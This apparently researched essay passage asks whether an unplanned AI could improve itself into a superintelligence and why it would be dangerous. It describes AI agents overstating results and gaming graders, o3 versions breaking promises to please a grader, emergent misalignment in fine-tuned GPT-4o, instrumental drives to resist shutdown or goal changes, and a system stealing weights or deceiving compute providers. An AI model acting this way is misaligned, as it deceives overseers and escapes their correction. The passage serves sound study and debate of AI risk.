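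*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) is less convincing. Hong and Hong trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the training five times. About 40% of the way through training, the output began to change from fragments to whole words, and the average length of a correct word grew from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The usual error curves showed nothing special. But a word counted as correct only if every letter was right, so part of the change could come from the same effect as in the 20-step example. The number of different correct words also grew over a quarter of the run, which is not very sudden.

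### One training run is a single draw

Chance explains some of the jumps between models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to do addition in hundreds of runs, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then tested the networks on longer sums than those in the training data. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error.

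As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. A developer who trains only one model of each size could see two failures followed by a success and mistake the last size for a threshold, even though a smaller model might have succeeded on another training run.

The same thing happened with a real language model of 500 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues reset some of its final parts at random 80 times, retraining it each time on news mixed with some exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, some of the resulting copies scored close to zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Copies of a model three times as large all reached about that level or better.

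Developers may be able to predict that a model of a certain size has a 30% chance of acquiring an ability, but they usually can't afford to train a very large model more than once.

Du and colleagues compared models by their average prediction error instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models and gave them 12 tests. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the error fell to about 2.2 (a perplexity of about 9). On the exams, the probability that the models gave to the right answer followed the same pattern. Another continuous measure improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't necessarily mean the models were getting better at the task.

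Scores began to rise at the threshold and did so gradually, so a developer who kept testing would still have had some time to react.

### Why a smooth average can hide a jump

Average prediction error falls so smoothly with model size that developers can forecast it well, but they can't tell much from it about any particular skill. Suppose one word fragment in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that suddenly learned to add might cut its error on those fragments from 4.5 to 0.01, as in the earlier example of addition. Its average error over all text would fall by only about 0.00045. If the average was 2, that is a drop of about 0.02%, too small to notice on a graph. Olsson's jump was visible only because using the earlier part of a text improves predictions almost everywhere.

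A smooth average may even consist entirely of jumps. Baherwani's team trained a small network to predict 16 digits, each of which depended on a different set of three earlier digits. The total error fell in steps as the network learned one set after another. These steps are easy to see with only 16 things to learn, but the curve would look smooth if there were millions, learned at different times. Schaeffer and his co-authors discuss a similar hypothesis, that text consists of many separate small tasks, and call it very interesting but unproven.

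Averages can also make gradual improvement look sudden. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that mixing easy and hard questions can produce an apparent threshold even if performance on each kind improves smoothly. It recommends checking whether a jump remains when the measure, the questions or the prompt is changed, and whether a new mechanism has appeared inside the model. The induction heads pass most of these checks, but many of the examples from 2022 have not been checked this way.

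### Forecasting abilities before they appear

Researchers have several ways to predict an ability that a model doesn't yet show. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure success rates too small for an ordinary test to detect, so a trend is visible while the ordinary score is still zero. Another method gives small models extra training on the task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and then estimates the size at which it would appear without that training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that such forecasts are still much less reliable than forecasts of average error.

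Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer networks that differed only in their random starting points and tried to forecast, during each run, when the network would learn to copy repeated sequences. Copying requires induction heads, which depend on a simpler mechanism that attends to the previous word. That mechanism appeared about 975 steps before the copying ability, or roughly 15% of the run. The overall error gave only about 50 steps of warning.

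Howe fixed the rule in advance, then tested it on 20 new runs with a different network or a different artificial language. The copying ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in 19 of them. The rule failed when the learning speed changed, because the delay more than doubled. A proportional version worked better. It predicts that the ability will appear at about 1.19 times the step of the early sign, so a sign at step 5,000 would mean copying at about step 5,950.

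The method can also raise false alarms. In an artificial language where attending to the previous word was useful even without copying, the early sign appeared in all ten runs in which Howe had made copying impossible to learn. He avoided these false alarms by also requiring a second sign in the network's behaviour.

These networks are very small, and a copying mechanism may be decades of progress away from anything dangerous. The larger obstacle is that Howe knew which ability to expect and which mechanism comes before it, while developers may know neither for an ability that nobody planned.

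### Jumps in the history of technology

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps above its earlier trend. By 2020, the research group AI Impacts had found ten events that each produced more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, on at least one measure. These include the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons. The group also found 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

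Jumps of that size therefore happen, but rarely. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain one, so their counts can't give the odds for a typical technology. Here too, whether a jump appears depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

Most of the ten cases were also deliberate projects. The people who laid the telegraph cable knew it would carry messages faster than a ship. A break in a trend can surprise someone who only looks at the graph without surprising the people doing the work, so these cases are weak evidence about machines that nobody meant to build.

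### The jump in Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, is a better test because, according to Anthropic, its skill at hacking was a by-product of training in coding and other general skills. This is plausible, since a programmer who can trace why code fails already knows much of what is needed to make it fail on purpose.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Mythos performed at a level that the trend from earlier models would have reached about seven months later, in about November. Epoch AI found it less clear how much Mythos had improved flaw-finding in practice.

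The difference between the two skills fits the 20-step example, although nobody has shown that this is the cause. A working attack often needs several steps to all succeed, so a modest gain in reliability can greatly increase the number of complete attacks, while finding a flaw can be useful on its own.

### How large a surprise does the record support?

In the best-documented surprise involving an important skill in a leading model, the skill arrived several months ahead of the trend. Jumps within training runs are sharper, but they involve small skills such as copying a sequence. None of these cases shows a model going from narrow ability to general intelligence in one step. That would require a great many separate skills to arrive together, and the evidence suggests that networks learn them at different times.

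If the trend is steep, a model only seven months ahead of it may be able to do things that nobody has prepared for. For example, software companies that expected to have until November to repair their systems would have had to do it by April. Seven months would bring more progress if AI began to speed up its own development.

The seven-month figure also exists only because researchers had been testing models' hacking skills for years. If nobody measures a skill, there is no trend to compare a new model with, and people may first learn of the skill from something a model does.

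## Could an unplanned system improve itself into a superintelligence?

If a new system is a few months ahead of the trend, people have a few months to catch up, unless the system uses that time to improve itself. I. J. Good described this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. Good wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

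Good gave a strong reason to think that such a machine could improve on its own design, but he did not show that each improvement would make the next one come sooner. Each machine could be better than the last and still take longer to design, in which case progress would slow.

### A model of the feedback loop

A simple model shows when progress speeds up and when it slows down. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be all the research done so far. Suppose that

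*S* = *R*^*r*,

so that each time *R* doubles, *S* doubles *r* times. Suppose also that AI does all the research, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *kS*.

For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of *S* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, but the software doing that research is twice as good. The time needed changes by a factor of

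2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1).

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time, which is exponential growth. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 8.5, the one after that 6, and so on. These times add up to 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months, at which point *S* would be infinite, which mathematicians call a singularity.

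The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |

Software could still improve quickly with *r* below 1. If automation made research ten times faster at the start, all these times would shrink to a tenth. With *r* at 0.7, software would then improve a thousandfold in about five years, even though progress would be slowing throughout.

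Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for image recognition are around 1.4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software in general, with 1.2 in the middle. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automated research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These figures are partly guesses, since nobody has yet observed research done without people.

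The model has several limitations. No program can get infinite work out of a chip, so *r* must eventually fall. Genewein and colleagues expect limits of this kind to slow growth into an S-shaped curve long before any singularity, but nobody knows where the slowdown would begin. Another limitation is that *S* measures efficiency, and software that is twice as efficient may be only slightly more intelligent.

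The model also leaves out experiments. AI researchers test most ideas by training networks, which takes chips and time. If thinking takes 80% of a project and waiting for experiments takes 20%, infinitely fast thinking makes the project only five times faster. Better ideas might reduce the number of experiments needed, but it is hard to tell by how much. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined data on four AI companies and got opposite answers from two reasonable methods. Researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips according to the first method, but not according to the second, which accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

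### Would one project race ahead?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued for this in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His best evidence is human evolution. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size, and their achievements went from stone tools to spaceflight. That suggests modest improvements to a mind can have enormous effects. Those brains were not redesigning themselves, so a machine that could redesign itself would have the added advantage of a feedback loop. Yudkowsky later pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017 that learned by playing against itself and, within three days, surpassed the version that had beaten a leading human player.

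In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how the brain learns, made a different case that the rise to superintelligence would be fast, even before the system began to improve itself. He expects researchers to get there by discovering a way of learning closer to the brain's, not through language models. The brain is evidence that this is possible, since much the same machinery lets people learn chemistry, run companies and fly to the Moon, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes guesses that once such a method does anything impressive, superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. A small group could do that work, perhaps on modest hardware, before anyone else took the method seriously.

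This is probably the best argument that a superintelligence could emerge unexpectedly. But it depends on a method nobody has found, and language models have already advanced further without it than many people thought possible.

Hanson thought that a lone project would be unlikely to outgrow everyone else. In his view, most progress comes from many small innovations, which companies buy, copy and trade. He also thought that a mind's power depends largely on how much it knows, and that even a well-designed mind needs time to build up knowledge. He still thought that growth could speed up sharply. The world economy doubled roughly every thousand years in the age of farming and every 15 years in the industrial age, and he thought another such change might bring doublings every few weeks or months. But he expected the whole economy to grow this way, rather than a single machine.

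Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that greatly speeds up research, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that speeds it up a little less, and many companies will be using it. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. He therefore expected the world to be changing very quickly by the time a superintelligence arrived.

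Christiano also responded to the evidence from evolution. He argued that natural selection was not directed at technological skill, so that skill could improve suddenly once selection happened to favour it. AI developers work on useful skills all the time, so they would find the easy gains early. But this argument is weaker for an unplanned ability, because nobody has been working on it.

Events so far fit Hanson's and Christiano's views better. Several companies have models of similar ability, hundreds of millions of people use them, and even Claude Mythos Preview, which was a jump in ability, was only about seven months ahead of the trend. Byrnes could fairly reply that the new method he has in mind has not arrived yet.

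### Can the growth continue?

Everyone in that dispute expects rapid growth of some kind, but the philosopher David Thorstad doubts it could last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that large increases in computing power have often produced much smaller gains in performance. Chess programs, for instance, have gained rating points at a fairly steady rate while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Predicting that intelligence will keep accelerating through many doublings therefore requires very good evidence, and Thorstad thinks the usual arguments don't provide it.

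This is a good reason to doubt an endless intelligence explosion, but it offers less reassurance about a short one. If five or ten doublings are enough to make a system far more capable than people, a later slowdown would make little difference to them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on people and organisations. A hospital, for example, cannot reorganise itself every time a better model comes out. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence, and see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Slow organisations would limit an AI that people choose to adopt more than one that improves itself inside a data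 centre, though even that system would eventually need chips, electricity and people's cooperation.

#### What could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues find no obstacle that would definitely stop the process. They describe four pathways to superintelligence and think past data can be used to forecast only one, building larger versions of existing systems. New kinds of AI are nearly impossible to predict, and the behaviour of large groups of agents is poorly understood. Self-improvement has no precedent, so it could accelerate rapidly, fade quickly or do anything in between.

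They distinguish three ways for AI to improve itself. It can write better code and designs for its successors. It can produce software tools, proofs and worked examples that save effort later and that its successors can train on. Or a group of agents can divide up its work, then use the time and computing power this saves to grow and specialise further. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and a Japanese form of chess by playing against itself, improved in the second way. Its design stayed fixed, but the moves it found by searching became training data for a better network, which made the next search better.

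AlphaZero could do this because the rules of the game determine who has won. Nobody has a comparable score for general intelligence, and it would be especially hard to make one for a system more capable than its examiners. A system trained on a faulty score would learn to exploit the faults. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also spent most of their effort on how they thought a grader would judge them. Genewein and colleagues call this difficulty the evaluation problem, and think it is one of the most plausible reasons for self-improvement to stall.

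Genewein and colleagues are less worried about research getting harder. They cite an estimate that keeping up the steady improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people took decades, but a company could run 18 times as many copies of an artificial researcher as soon as it had the chips. They estimate that hardware per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these would multiply the number of copies a company could run by about 11 each year, so an 18-fold increase would take little more than a year, or about two years if spending stayed flat. The extra copies would only speed up the thinking, so even a million artificial researchers would still have to wait for a factory to make a chip or for a chemical reaction to finish.

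Another possible limit is that AI systems learn mostly from concepts that people have already worked out. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on the same amount of text, but only on science from before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If AI can't form new basic concepts without studying the physical world for itself, it could advance no faster than experiments allow. AI's recent record in mathematics doesn't settle this, since a computer can check a proof without any experiment.

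Their remaining obstacles are a shortage of good training data, the rising cost of chips and energy, the possibility that neural networks are not enough, and a deliberate slowdown. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily at the same time as OpenAI described how much faster its research had become.

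### How much does AI speed up AI research now?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these figures depend partly on what the researchers think is worth trying.

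A laboratory could raise these success rates without making faster progress, for example if people used the time they saved to check the agents' work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the pace of progress. The researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

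This finding is important, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that the pace stayed the same apart from a single jump at Mythos, but someone who saw only the public models could argue this, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

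Agents do worse when they have to come up with the ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training method. The researchers chose a recently published method, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and used models that had never seen the paper. The agents could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. Their best result was 15% of the improvement that the human method gave, and they overstated their results in their write-ups. The test covers only one invention, and the budget was tiny compared with that of a leading laboratory. But Epoch AI, which ran the test, has also tried the newest models on its own everyday work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

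These results can all be true. If half of a laboratory's work is coding, checking and other well-defined jobs, and AI does that half almost instantly, the laboratory will work about twice as fast. It can't go much faster until AI also does some of the other half, which includes deciding what to try and noticing when an approach has failed. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

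A doubled pace isn't enough to infer *r* either, because any good tool speeds up research once. Estimating *r* would take several rounds of measurements to see whether the resulting improvements speed up research again by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that many forecasters have relied on the wrong measurements. They often use METR's estimates of how long a task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he extends those estimates to the best model of September 2026 and gets 26.7 hours for tasks that it completes 80% of the time. He derives much shorter times from OpenAI's internal data, about 12 minutes, and from Google's, about 9 minutes. The METR-based figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

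Part of this contrast may come from the 80% standard. Real tasks are often vague, and some are impossible. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, no system could reach 80%. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which suggests that they can often do long jobs but can't yet do them reliably. In METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

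### The forecasts for 2027

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* said that agents might match human researchers on projects lasting months "in under a decade" if trends held. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects more capable AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI systems that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

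Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, which they use to calculate that AI progress is 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This is a bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips and experiments, which more productive employees do not supply. They then use several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date |
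|---|---|
| A detailed model of AI progress, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about which research to do | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but the methods are less independent than they look, since several draw on information from Anthropic. If METR's estimate is too high, some of the dates will be too early. The earliest date also depends on assumptions about the recent past. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, it predicted slower progress.

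Their record is mixed. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure that later data raised to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive of those forecasts gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think had happened by November. Such a surprising observation is a reason to doubt the old model, as they do, but also to check the observation. They published the new forecast quickly because of its urgency and acknowledged that it might contain errors.

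These forecasts are about the world's best-funded laboratories, which are trying to automate their own research, so we can infer little from them about what a mail program might do.

### A system without a laboratory

If a company's mail software turned out to be generally intelligent, it would start without its own chips, money or research staff. If it relied on a language model accessed over the internet, it wouldn't even have a copy of the model's parameters. It could make itself better at some jobs by rewriting the code around the model, saving useful notes and building tools. But it couldn't train a better version of the model unless the model's owner allowed it or it stole a copy.

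Software that uses a downloadable model would have the model's parameters and could adjust them on a small scale. Building a successor from scratch would take far more computing power. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP every second would need almost 30,000 years to do that much computation. A thousand such chips would need almost 30 years and would cost about $17.5 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. With 100,000 chips, it would take less than four months. Few organisations could supply that many, and the system would have to persuade, pay or deceive one of them.

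The growth model leads to a similar conclusion. If the pace of research is proportional to the number of chips, a project with a thousandth of a leading laboratory's chips would take 1,000 years over its first doubling instead of one. That estimate is too high, because copies of a researcher working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and a small project wastes less effort on this. If the pace grew only with the square root of the number of chips, the first doubling would take about 32 years. A lone system could also copy what the laboratories publish, but then its progress would depend on theirs.

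The mail system would also have to choose its own problems, which is the difficult half of research. Anthropic can work twice as fast with AI that is poor at choosing problems, because its staff choose them. The mail system has no staff, so it would need to be good at nearly every part of research before the self-improvement loop could start.

Byrnes's argument is the main exception. If superintelligence needs only a better method and a modest number of chips, a system clever enough to find the method might not need a laboratory. The obstacle also shrinks every year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of running a given AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If those trends last, unplanned self-improvement on ordinary hardware might be much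 more plausible in the 2030s than it is now.

If the unplanned jump happened inside an AI company, most of these obstacles would disappear. OpenAI's agents already write research code and monitor training runs, and some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, according to Udinmwen's report. A model that suddenly became much better at research could start improving its successor without breaking into any systems, because it would already be used for that work. Its developers might be pleased with the results for some time before they realised how large the jump had been.

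## Why would a mind that nobody designed be dangerous?

If a superintelligence emerged unexpectedly, nobody would have chosen its goals, tested it at its new level of ability or taken responsibility for what it did. A company that builds powerful AI on purpose usually writes down how the system should behave and tests it for dangerous skills before releasing it. If a company's mail software turned out to be superintelligent, the company would have tested only how well it sorted mail. The company would probably assume that the developer of the underlying AI model had made it safe, but the developer would have tested the model without the company's tools, passwords and stored notes.

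This difference is smaller than it sounds, because engineers can't write goals or methods directly into a neural network. The makers of a planned superintelligence might therefore not know its goals either, but they would at least have a reason to check.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known argument for danger is that very different goals can give a system reasons to take the same intermediate steps, so its exact goal matters less than one might think. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom, who calls the pattern instrumental convergence, developed it further in *Superintelligence*. For example, one machine's goal might be to prove theorems and another's to make paper clips. Both have to keep running, and both would do better with more computers, energy and money. Each also has a reason to stop people from changing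 its goal, because with a different goal it would prove fewer theorems or make fewer paper clips.

The argument depends on several premises:

1. The system chooses actions by predicting how well they will serve a goal.
2. The goal is open-ended, so more time or resources would always help at least a little.
3. The system understands that people could switch it off, change it or limit its resources.
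4. Nothing else in its goals outweighs the advantage of preventing this.
5. The system is capable enough to succeed.

The argument applies best to capable agents that work on long projects. It applies less well to a route planner, which doesn't represent the possibility that someone could switch it off. It also applies less well to a language model that answers one question and stops, which may encode a great deal of information about people but may have no goal that lasts beyond the answer.

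Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the argument with a robot that has to fetch coffee and can't if someone switches it off. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied in 2019 that the robot would have no reason to keep running once it had delivered the coffee. He thought engineers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. That is a fair reply about a carefully designed machine, but no engineer would think about safeguards for a superintelligence that nobody expected. However, most ordinary software has a bounded task, so an accidental mind might have bounded goals too.

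Alex Turner and colleagues put the argument in mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). For example, suppose a machine can end up in ten states. Being switched off leads to one, and staying on lets it choose among the other nine. If each state is equally likely to be the best one for its goal, staying on is the better choice for 90% of goals. The paper proves more general results in which keeping options open is the better choice for most goals.

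But nobody picks an AI system's goals at random, and training could make a willingness to be switched off much more common than one in ten. The theorems also describe perfect strategies, which trained networks don't follow.

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow analysed rational agents with random goals. He found that they tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires unchanged and give them more choices later. He found no general tendency to pursue the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gaining resources, and concluded that the argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

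Instrumental convergence is a good reason to expect trouble from a capable system with an open-ended goal, but it doesn't show that an unplanned system would have such a goal.

### Does a drive to dominate have to evolve?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. Natural selection gave humans both, and ancestors who competed for status and resources left more descendants. A machine that did not evolve this way would have no such drive unless someone built it in.

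One answer is instrumental convergence, since a machine can find power useful without enjoying it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues instead that AI systems will undergo natural selection. Selection needs variation, differences in success, and some inheritance of the traits that lead to success. Companies build many different systems, people keep the ones that do well, and new systems copy features from old ones. Because natural selection usually favours selfishness, Hendrycks expected competition to favour selfish AI systems.

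In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet these conditions but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets them, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders stop aggressive dogs from reproducing. The result depends on who controls reproduction. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy and which to discard, they can select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich add that engineers often redesign systems in large steps and borrow features from competitors, which makes the process even less like evolution in the wild.

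They accept that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. Some people breed fighting dogs, and an army could similarly select AI systems for how well they kill. They also agree with Hendrycks about the danger of AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Natural selection could then favour the systems that are best at surviving, regardless of what people want.

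However, a breeder can select only for what the breeder checks. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection that already happens among AI agents. A training procedure runs many copies of a model and carries forward those whose actions earned a reward. Customers give the next job to the agent that completed the last one. In some test environments, an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished the task, so it rewards finishing even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. This is like breeding dogs for how many sheep they bring back without checking whether the sheep are hurt.

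Boudry and Friederich consider whether a selfish system could hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. They object that this assumes the system is already selfish, which is what the argument was supposed to explain. But a system could also behave well under observation simply because it had learned to please whoever was scoring it, and researchers have found some evidence of this.

### Models that learn to please their grader

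Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a high score, often given by an automated grader. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader will score highly and do that. As long as the grader gives high scores only for what the developers intended, the model behaves the same either way.

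*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers trained two copies of a model on artificial documents that gave each copy a different false belief. One copy was taught that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Both copies were then given a task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model mostly follows its grader, the two copies should behave very differently.

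They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise and finished the task about 87% of the time before reading any of the documents. On 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on small matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. The results changed much less during training when the documents set users against company leaders and didn't mention a grader.

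*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes pleasing the grader from cheating. A well-known program for a boat-racing game cheated, in a sense, when it circled to collect points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a grader. Another model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly. That model behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it thinks something is checking its work.

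But the two can reinforce each other. When Højmark and colleagues tested an open model trained to cheat, learning what the grader would reward changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

The o3 results come from versions without the safety training that developers add before release, and models sometimes identify such experiments as tests. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect when repeating the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading models, so the effect may require a more capable model or more training, or it may depend on something specific to OpenAI's training run.

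#### Why would such a trait spread?

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December by Teun van der Weij and six co-authors, presents a mathematical framework for this question. The framework is meant to measure which pressures in training make a trait more or less common, so that developers can deal with the cause instead of the symptoms.

A simplified calculation shows how such a pressure works. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in one out of 1,000 attempts. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round of training makes both kinds of attempt more common in proportion to their success, the odds that the model thinks about the grader grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After about 38 rounds, it does so half the time, even if nobody intended or noticed the change.

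A model trained on a single task may soon learn to do equally well without thinking about the grader, so doing so no longer gives it an advantage. But if the same amount of training covers a hundred tasks, the model gets about a hundredth as much practice at each, while thinking about the grader may help with all of them. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely on this strategy more as training continues, because it scores well in many environments. More varied training, with the same total computation, could therefore make models more likely to seek reward. Developers also use varied training to try to make models more general, so the conditions that make unplanned general intelligence more likely might also make it more likely to pursue a high score instead of its task.

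If a system has learned only to please graders, its behavior is hard to predict where no grader exists. Højmark and colleagues add that some systems might please graders only as a means to another goal, and would have no reason to keep doing so once nobody could correct them.

### Emergent misalignment

A small amount of narrow training can also change a model's character in ways that seem unrelated to the training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the retrained model's answers were hostile or harmful, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave almost no such answers.

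The model stayed normal after training on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the bad code alone did not cause the change. A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would secretly give people bad code, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got an even stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice and other harmful guidance, and found the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, traced much of the effect to internal signals associated with villainous characters. They largely reversed it with a few hundred good examples, so the change is not always hard to undo once someone notices it.

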